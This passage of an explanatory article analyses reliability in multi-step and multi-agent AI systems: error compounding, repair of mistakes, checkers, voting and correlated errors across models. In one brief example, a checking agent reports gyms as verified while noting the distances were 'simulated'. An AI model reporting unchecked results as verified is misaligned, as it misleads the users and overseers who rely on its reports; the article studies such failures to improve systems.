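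The product was too low in ALFWorld and much too high in Zhao's experiment because the success rates were measured in different settings. Lin and colleagues measured each step's rate within the long task, so the rates already included any added difficulty. In Zhao's experiment, the 87% that one might square came from a shorter task. A developer who tests parts on short tasks and then chains them together may face both errors at once, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

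Errors at successive steps do not always depend on each other. Lin and colleagues also gave a model, Qwen2.5-32B, chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or trivia, and had it answer them in one conversation or in separate ones. In three of the four conditions, the correlation between errors was close to zero, and multiplying the success rates predicted well how often the whole chain was correct. For mathematics problems in separate conversations, the prediction was 39% and the actual figure was 38%. In the fourth condition, mathematics in a single conversation, the correlation was 0.09, and 42% of chains were entirely correct, compared with a predicted 37%. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the result barely reached statistical significance and was one of four tests, with no correction for multiple testing. The near-zero correlations are also weak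 evidence about agents, because no question used the answer to an earlier one.

Overconfidence about single answers was a much larger source of error in the same chains. For mathematics in a single conversation, the model's stated confidences in each answer multiplied to a forecast of 84% on average, twice the true success rate of 42%. The researchers calculated that overconfidence added 47 points to the forecast, while ignoring the dependence between steps changed it by only 5.

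## Can a later part repair an earlier mistake?

Both Kremer's function and the constant-hazard model treat every mistake as final, but agents can sometimes recover from a wrong step. If later parts repair enough of the earlier mistakes, a long series of imperfect steps can be reliable.

### A model of repair

Suppose that each step fails with probability f, and that a later part catches and fixes the failure with probability r. The effective failure rate, which counts only the failures that nothing fixes, is

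f(1 − r).

If steps fail independently and one unrepaired failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ, where f is the probability that a step fails and r is the probability that a failure is repaired. The table shows a 20-step task in which each step fails 5% of the time.

| Share of failures repaired (r) | Effective failure rate per step | Success on the whole task |
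|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 90% |

Repairing half of the failures has the same effect as halving the failure rate, so a developer can choose whichever is easier. Repair also changes which part is the bottleneck. A coding step might fail 20% of the time, but if tests lead to a fix in 95% of those cases, its effective failure rate is 1%. The step that interprets the user's request might fail only 3% of the time, but if no later part rechecks the request, its effective rate stays at 3% and it causes more failures than the coding step.

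A part that looks for errors will sometimes "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils correct steps with probability b, the effective failure rate becomes f(1 − r) + (1 − f)b. When most steps are already right, even a small b can undo much of the benefit of repair, because there are many more correct steps to spoil than wrong ones to fix. With f at 5% and r at 0.5, a b of only 2% cuts success on the 20-step task from 60% to 41%, compared with 36% without any repair.

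### How often agents repair their own mistakes

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to r. The study identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operated desktop programs or websites, and checked whether the agent resolved each error without help. On desktop tasks, agents resolved 55% of errors, typically within two steps. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 resolved 33%, though the records of those runs had no screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries. In the 20-step example, repair rates of 55% and 33% would give success rates of about 63% and 50%.

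Smaller models may do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its mistaken steps in long tasks with tools, as judged by another model.

Duan and colleagues also compared how many errors agents repaired with whether they completed the task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Partial repair brought no visible benefit, as one would expect if a single unrepaired error is enough to make a task fail. But a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so some errors must have been harmless. And 40% of the runs with every recorded error repaired still failed, perhaps because the repairs used up the available steps or because the annotators missed a mistake. Easy tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely, so we can't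 tell from this comparison how much repair itself contributed.

Repair also depends on timing. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025. Of the 1,184 runs that failed, half had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never got back on course, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble. This suggests that a check at the end of a run often comes too late for the agent to recover, and that earlier tests would raise r. The researchers identified the point of no return in hindsight, by seeing that the agent never recovered, so a better agent might have recovered after it.

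Agents often ignore evidence of an error when it appears. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, and in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Complete repairs would be rare in this sample anyway, because it contains only failed runs, and runs with a complete repair would mostly have succeeded.

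The same annotations suggest that restoring the agent to an earlier state is often not enough. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to a saved state of both its context and its environment while keeping information from the failed attempt. The paper reports that this system completed more tasks than the methods it was compared with.

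### Re-derivability

To repair an earlier mistake, a later part must notice it and have some way to work out the right answer. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this second requirement re-derivability, meaning the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem.

They tested its effect on a pipeline of four stages, which extracted the facts from an arithmetic word problem, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. By default, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. The researchers inserted a bogus intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output. They showed the original problem again to zero, one, two or three of the later stages and kept everything else the same. Four small open-weight models each attempted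 the same 120 problems.

| Model | One direct call, no pipeline | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline, no fault, problem shown to all later stages | Pipeline with fault | Pipeline with fault, problem shown to all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 19.2% | 58.3% |
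| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% | 13.3% | 36.7% |

With the fault present, showing the problem to all three later stages raised accuracy by 23.3 points (Llama-3.1-8B) to 39.2 points (Qwen3-14B and Phi-4). Most of the gain came from showing it to the stage immediately after the fault. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 21% to 53% when only that stage saw the problem and to 60% when two stages did, but it did not rise further when all three did. Showing the problem to only the first of these stages added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that already used about 920.

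The researchers tested whether the problem's content helped or only the longer prompt did. They replaced every word of the problem with a blank, which kept the prompts about the same length. Accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%, about what the models scored when the later stages did not receive the problem. As the researchers restored more of the words, accuracy rose on all four models, so the content made the difference.

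Only part of the gain came from repair. Showing the problem also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 30 points when there was no fault, presumably because the hand-offs between stages lose information even when nothing has gone wrong. Subtracting each model's no-fault gain leaves 9 points for repair on Qwen3-14B, 26 on Qwen3-8B, 40 on Phi-4 and 5 on Llama. The figures for Qwen3-14B and Llama are too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for repair is stronger in a second pipeline with three stages, where the effect was between 16 and 43 points and clear on all four models.

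Even without a fault, the plain pipeline scored 12.5 to 31.7 points lower than a single direct call on three of the four models, and its small lead on Phi-4 could be chance. The three-stage pipeline roughly tied with a single call.

The data processing inequality helps explain why splitting the work brought no advantage. This theorem says that processing a message can't add information about the message's source, so a stage that sees only a summary can at best match one that sees the whole problem. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to teams of agents, with an important exception. Real models don't always use a long context well, and when they don't, the paper argues, a well-designed team may recover the relevant information more reliably than a single model.

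When re-derivability is high, a later stage can rebuild everything from the original problem, so it could have done the earlier stages' work itself. It acts as a spare for them, which makes the system partly parallel. Delegation is most useful when the later stage can't do the earlier work, so this kind of repair is least available there. In the enzyme example, the orchestrator could notice that the search tool had fetched the wrong enzyme by comparing its name with the user's request. But it couldn't recalculate a wrong temperature prediction from the sequence, because the system needs a specialist model for that. A checker might still reject the prediction, but the system would then need another attempt or another source.

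The experiment tested only small models with their "thinking" mode switched off, and only one kind of fault, always in the first stage. Models that reason before answering might reject the bogus step more often. On Llama, the fault had no statistically clear effect on the plain pipeline, so that model offers little evidence about repair. According to Bu and colleagues, no widely used agent framework restricts each stage to the previous stage's output by default, so most real pipelines are probably less fragile than this one. The full history of earlier outputs doesn't replace the original problem, though, because the history contains the fault. When later stages had a history containing the fault, also showing them the problem raised accuracy on all four models.

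### When a wrong message overrides a right answer

A model can accept another model's mistake even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models the evidence for questions from five benchmarks, with and without a message from another model that had already attempted the question. On 2,667 questions that the models could answer correctly from the evidence alone, the message led them to a wrong answer 297 times (11%). The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. The researchers examined 82 of these cases, and in 77 the model had copied the wrong answer from the message.

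Telling the models that the message was unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them to prioritize the evidence. Pointing to the exact location of the mistake helped more than a general warning, but a system can do this only if it has already found the mistake.

Deleting messages isn't a simple solution either, because most are useful. On three benchmarks, deleting wrong messages raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, while deleting correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25. For a filter to raise accuracy overall, about 66% of the messages it deleted would have to be wrong on one benchmark, and about 94% on another.

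Bu and colleagues found a similar risk when they added an inspector to review the pipeline's work. With the fault present, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could see the original problem than with one that couldn't. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't change any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a pipeline with no fault, that inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. In the repair model's terms, it had a high b and little or no r.

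### Agent teams with and without a central check

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of agent team. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using nine models and six benchmarks. The researchers matched computing budgets so that a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation.

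In relative terms, the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement over a single agent to a 70.0% decline. The improvement was on a set of financial analysis tasks, where a team with an orchestrator raised average success from 35% to 63%. Its agents could study company filings, regulatory news and operations separately, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The decline was on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, where a team of independent agents cut success from 57% to 17%. Each move in PlanCraft depends on the one before, and one of the paper's examples takes a single agent only three steps. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%.

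| Architecture | Average success | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with no central check | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under an orchestrator that checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The amplification figures in the last column estimate how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. A value of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent already failed on 53% of them. Failure rates differed far less, at 63% for the independent agents and 54% for those under an orchestrator. Central checking was therefore associated with fewer failures, but on average the team that used it still failed about as often as a single agent. The independent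 team was also a weak baseline, since its final step joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.

In a regression by Kim and colleagues, error amplification did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66). This doesn't show that spreading errors are harmless, because the researchers assigned each architecture a single amplification value for all benchmarks. With only five values, the regression could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the architectures' other features, such as communication overhead. Amplification seemed to do more harm where a single agent performed well (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correcting for testing 19 predictors.

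The regression explains 37% of the variance in results it was not fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of model ability. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The most robust finding is that a team's advantage over a single agent shrinks or disappears once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks.

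### Failures at the boundaries between parts

Benchmarks mostly test systems whose parts fit together as their designers intended, but in deployed systems the connections between parts can fail. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. They conclude that compound systems fail in ways their components do not, where one component passes its output to another.

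The method partly guarantees this conclusion, because Paul and Nandy admitted only incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and classified each one by the boundary where it began. The sample therefore can't show what share of all failures begin at boundaries. At least one of their examples is doubtful. They describe a threshold of 0.85 that became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs and then failed an equality test. But those are the same number in the standard number format of Python and TypeScript, the two languages involved.

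The study is more useful for the kinds of failure it describes. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while its output got worse. People took 4.2 days on average to detect such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. One case involved an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. A scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, but the program that processed users' queries kept using the old one. The search tool returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

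No later part repaired the mistake in that case, and the fault affected every query until someone noticed it. This violates the repair model's assumption that each failure is a separate event. Retrying wouldn't have helped, because a second search of the broken index would have returned the same irrelevant documents.

The surrounding software can also hide a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those failures.

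Checks on the content passed between parts can catch some of these problems. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components, injected faults into it and added "quality gates", such as a check that the retrieved documents are similar enough to the query. The gates caught 73% of the silent failures and added about an eighth of a second to a typical request. The injected faults came from the study's own list of failure types, so the gates would probably catch a smaller share of faults outside that list.

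## When do repeated attempts and extra models make up for weak ones?

When no later part can repair a mistake, a system can try again or use a different model. As in any parallel arrangement, this works only if the system can identify a good answer and the attempts don't all fail on the same tasks.

### Coverage and selection

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of producing at least one right answer. Researchers call this chance coverage. But the system has to return a single answer, so

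success = coverage × chance of choosing a right answer when there is one.

A checker makes the choice. Let p be the model's success rate per attempt, and let the checker pass a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right with probability

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If the checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or 51%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts can't raise this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that picks at random among the answers that pass and fails if none does. With N attempts, of which a share s = tp + f(1 − p) pass on average, it is

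(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

| Attempts | Coverage | Success with this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 51% |

The attempts are in parallel, so only one has to succeed, but they are in series with the checker, which must recognize the correct one. Extra attempts therefore make up for the weak model until the checker limits the system's performance.

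A pass from the checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. Here it multiplies them by 20, from 1:19 to 20:19. A weak model starts from worse odds, so it needs a much better checker than a strong model does. The next table shows the highest success rate that any number of attempts can reach if the checker passes every right answer.

| Share of wrong answers that pass | Model right 5% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
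|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |

Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, provided that the system can make more attempts. A strict checker might pass only 20% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones. With the 5% model, its success rate is 39% after 50 attempts, below the lenient checker's 51%, but rises to 91% after 500.

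Iyengar found the same trade-off in records of an AI agent fixing software bugs, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had only one attempt, a moderately strict checker lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes that the agent had no chance to replace. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the error rates from a small sample of graded tasks, used no checker for one attempt, a lenient checker for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The formula also implies that a system should stop at the first answer that passes, because later passing answers are no more likely to be right. On a set of programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no effect on success.

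### Checkers that are almost never wrong

Proof checkers come closest to the ideal. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and an invalid proof doesn't pass, so success equals coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 130 problems stated in Lean. With enough attempts, it proved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt at each.

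A proof checker can also fail to accept a valid proof, for example by running out of time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this is less of a problem, because the system can generate more proofs until one passes. However, the checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates the original problem into Lean incorrectly, any proof it accepts will be of the wrong theorem.

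Even with a perfect checker, coverage grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using the success rates on individual problems, Iyengar calculates that ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 83% after 100 attempts and 98% after 10,000.

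Some problems remain unsolved after any practical number of attempts. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia, an older family of models, on programming contest problems. None of the models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included little code.

Growth can be slow even when one attempt doesn't influence the next. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined five separate sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is therefore a good guide to each problem separately, but it is inaccurate when p is an average across problems.

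Repeated attempts can be cheap as well as effective. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

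In these results, though, the same tests selected and graded the fixes. A wrong fix that passed counted as a success, so the 56% doesn't measure how often this happened. Programmers fixing a new bug also rarely have a ready-made test for the right fix.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues took two sets of short programming problems, used the original tests as the checker, and graded the results with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, a program that passed was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's first unchecked attempt, so those models couldn't have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

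Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result. Among programs that were wrong, 31% of those by GPT-4o passed the original tests, compared with only 1.5% of those by the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both results can hold because Iyengar measures the chance that a wrong program passes, while the earlier result is the chance that a passing program is wrong. If, for example, GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. GPT-4o's mistakes would be harder to catch, but it would make far fewer of them. A developer who changes the model should therefore measure the checker's error rate again.

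A wrong answer that passes may also do more harm than no answer. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, returning an answer is worthwhile only when the chance that it is right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the harm and benefit are equal, and 80% when the harm is four times the benefit. Problems that need the most attempts tend to be the hardest, and their passing answers are the most likely to be wrong. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing, and was zero for some weak models when mistakes were very harmful.

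For the many tasks that have no tests, developers often use language models as judges. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight judges on answers to 500 MATH problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of only 1.8. A majority vote over nine calls to random judges did slightly worse, accepting 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake.

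On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the success rate by 4.8 points. Extra judging raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. Predicting whether it will do so seems to require grading some answers by hand.

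### Choosing by vote

A system with no checker can return its most common answer, but the accuracy of this method usually levels off long before coverage does. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while the best result from voting or from a model that scores answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Bay and Yearick explain that voting plateaus because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make failure more certain. Voting can therefore do no better than the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. For the small model with 256 attempts per problem, this share was about 45%, which the vote reached after roughly 64 attempts, while coverage was 88%.

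The vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and spreads the other 70% over many different answers, the right answer will still win. With only two possible answers, the model would have to be right more than half of the time. In the same data, the model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of problems. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most attempts failed but the wrong answers differed from one another.

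Because tasks usually mix easy and hard questions, adding votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* reports this pattern on several language tasks. For example, a model might be right 85% of the time on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and right 40% of the time on the rest.

| Attempts in the vote | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
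|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 61% |

After five attempts, there is little left to gain on the easy questions and still a lot to lose on the hard ones.

### Failures with a common cause

A developer might hope that a second model will succeed where the first one fails. Engineers who build backup systems have long had to estimate how often this hope is justified. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each unit's failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, and that the rest are independent. If each of n units fails with probability q, they all fail together with a probability of about

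βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Two independent units that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. If they share a fifth of their failures, they fail together about 2.6% of the time (0.02 + 0.08²).

| Number of units | All fail, no shared causes | All fail, β = 0.2 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | Almost never | 2.0% | 1.0% |

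Because of shared causes, the probability that all units fail together can't drop below βq, however many units are added. Two units with β = 0.1 fail together less often than ten units with β = 0.2, so a developer with one spare gains more by making it different from the original than by adding eight more of the same kind.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having different people write the same program separately. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of the 27 versions, 23 failed in fewer than one in a thousand of the million random test cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. Sometimes different programmers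 had made the same logical mistake.

### How often language models fail together

Language models have more in common than those students did, since many learn from similar text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern has continued, better models are less useful as backups for one another, even though they are better components.

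In forecasting, models' errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is probably unavoidable, because forecasters with the same information are surprised by the same events.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlations like these into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

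n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no panel of such models could be worth more than 2.6. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote, while the real panel was right 72% of the time. All nine agreed on the wrong answer or were otherwise all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one.

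Kohli's figures may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Several studies compare a vote with the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models on several subjects and recorded how often all the models got the same question wrong. Any system that returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a chosen model, will also get those questions wrong.

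| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | – | 94.8% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 84.6% | – | 100% |

The last column makes the models look more complementary than they are. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time, so the law results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answers the vote misses. Chen's results show how much luck contributes. With the options present, at least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, every model was wrong on ten of them.

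Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often a large group will fail together. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of problems. The actual figure was 5.2%, though that is only 17 problems. Chen explains the gap with a statistical model of nearly the same form as the beta-factor model, in which every model fails on a few questions and failures on the rest are independent. Adding models then reduces the independent failures but doesn't help with the questions that every model gets wrong.

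Extra models can still help if they are about as good as the best one. Chen had every possible team of three from 15 models vote on a hard set of questions. The vote scored on average 10 points lower than the team's best member, mainly because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Iyengar found a similar gain of 1.6 points from splitting attempts at MATH problems between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently.

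Sending each question to the right model would avoid outvoting, but it requires knowing which model to trust. Chen tried four ways of predicting the right model from the wording of the question, including asking another language model. On a mixed set of questions, perfect choices would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. The most successful method gained about a tenth of that, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

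### Votes on top of votes

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so one model can't read every message from a very large team and count the votes. One solution is to vote in layers, with small groups passing their decisions up to other groups. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when layered voting turns many weak opinions into a strong one and when it loses the little information they contain.

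They measure a model's edge over chance on yes-or-no questions as twice its accuracy minus one, so that 50% accuracy is an edge of 0 and 100% is an edge of 1. Two things reduce the benefit of a vote. Messages can garble a vote with probability ε, which multiplies its edge by γ = 1 − 2ε. And with probability ρ, all members of a group vote the same way, as if they were one model. For a small edge, each layer multiplies it by

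γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)g),

where g is the gain from an independent vote, 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If the result is above 1, the edge grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If it is 1 or below, every layer loses information and a deep enough system does no better than a coin toss. With independent votes in groups of three, the edge grows only if messages garble fewer than one vote in six, the same limit that von Neumann found for unreliable switches.

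The table applies this to groups of three in which messages garble 5% of votes and the models start at 55% accuracy.

| Chance that a group votes as one (ρ) | Multiplier per layer | Accuracy after 10 layers | Accuracy after unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 54.5% | 50% |

Ten layers of groups of three require 59,049 models, so even in the first row, reaching 87% takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the layered vote with a single model given the same total computation. In the first row, tripling the number of models multiplies the edge by 1.26. If tripling a single model's computation would multiply its edge by more than 1.26, the developer should use the computation on that model instead. They also prove that under this kind of voting, the edge cannot grow faster than the square root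 of the number of models.

The theory probably overstates how well layered voting works, because it assumes that models share failures within a group but that mistakes in different groups are independent. With perfect messages, it predicts that accuracy will approach 100% even when ρ is 0.8. The measurements above suggest that some questions mislead nearly every model, and on those all the groups would pass the same wrong answer upwards. Liu and colleagues checked their formulas only in simulations built on the same assumptions. They note that the theory broadly agrees with Kim and colleagues' experiments on agent teams, but they did not fit it to those data.

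### What copies of one model can add

Many systems run several copies of one model with different instructions and merge the results. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) ask when merging can produce an output that no single set of instructions could. They describe an output by how much of each characteristic it has, such as how many references a reading list has on each topic. The designer can instruct a copy only in terms of broader categories than these, and the model's abilities limit which combinations of characteristics it can produce. Each copy then gives the output that best satisfies its instructions.

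They prove that merging can help only if it does at least one of three things:

- It produces an output that no copy is able to produce. For example, if every copy includes some invented references, keeping only the references that appear on two lists may remove them.
- It covers more characteristics than the separate outputs do, as when one copy lists papers on one topic, another lists papers on a second, and the system joins the lists.
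- It balances outputs that are each at a limit of what the model can do. If one copy leans as far as it can towards theory and another towards experiments, the merged list can fall between them.

A merging rule that does none of these adds nothing, no matter how poorly the designer can steer the model. Doing one of them isn't always enough, but the paper gives stricter conditions that are sufficient. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan constructed an example of each mechanism in a small task where OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, wrote reading lists. These examples show that the mechanisms can occur in real models, but not how often they matter in practice.

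The theory leaves out chance. It assumes each copy already does the best it can, whereas in repeated sampling a second attempt with the same instructions helps because it may turn out differently. The theory therefore fits a research assistant that sends copies of a model to investigate different topics better than it fits a program that tries to fix the same bug 250 times. The two cases overlap in the first mechanism, since comparing two lists removes an invented reference only if just one copy invented it.

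## Does a weak coordinating model hold back strong tools?

In many systems, the orchestrator chooses the tools, words the requests, judges the replies and merges the results without a fixed rule. Every task passes through it, so it is in series with the rest of the system, even when the tools back one another up.

Suppose an orchestrator does its part correctly 80% of the time. It can call two independent tools that each succeed 70% of the time, and only one needs to succeed. The chance that at least one does is 91%, so the system succeeds on 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73%, of tasks. On Birnbaum's measure, the orchestrator has an importance of 0.91 and each tool only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A one-point improvement in the orchestrator therefore raises the system's success rate almost four times as much as a one-point improvement in one tool.

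On the opposite view, the orchestrator only needs to know whom to ask. A hospital receptionist can't treat patients but can send them to the right doctor. If the orchestrator passes on questions and replies unchanged, its own ignorance does no harm. Let r be the share of questions it sends to the better of two tools, and q₁ and q₂ the success rates of the better and the worse one. The system then succeeds at a rate of

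rq₁ + (1 − r)q₂.

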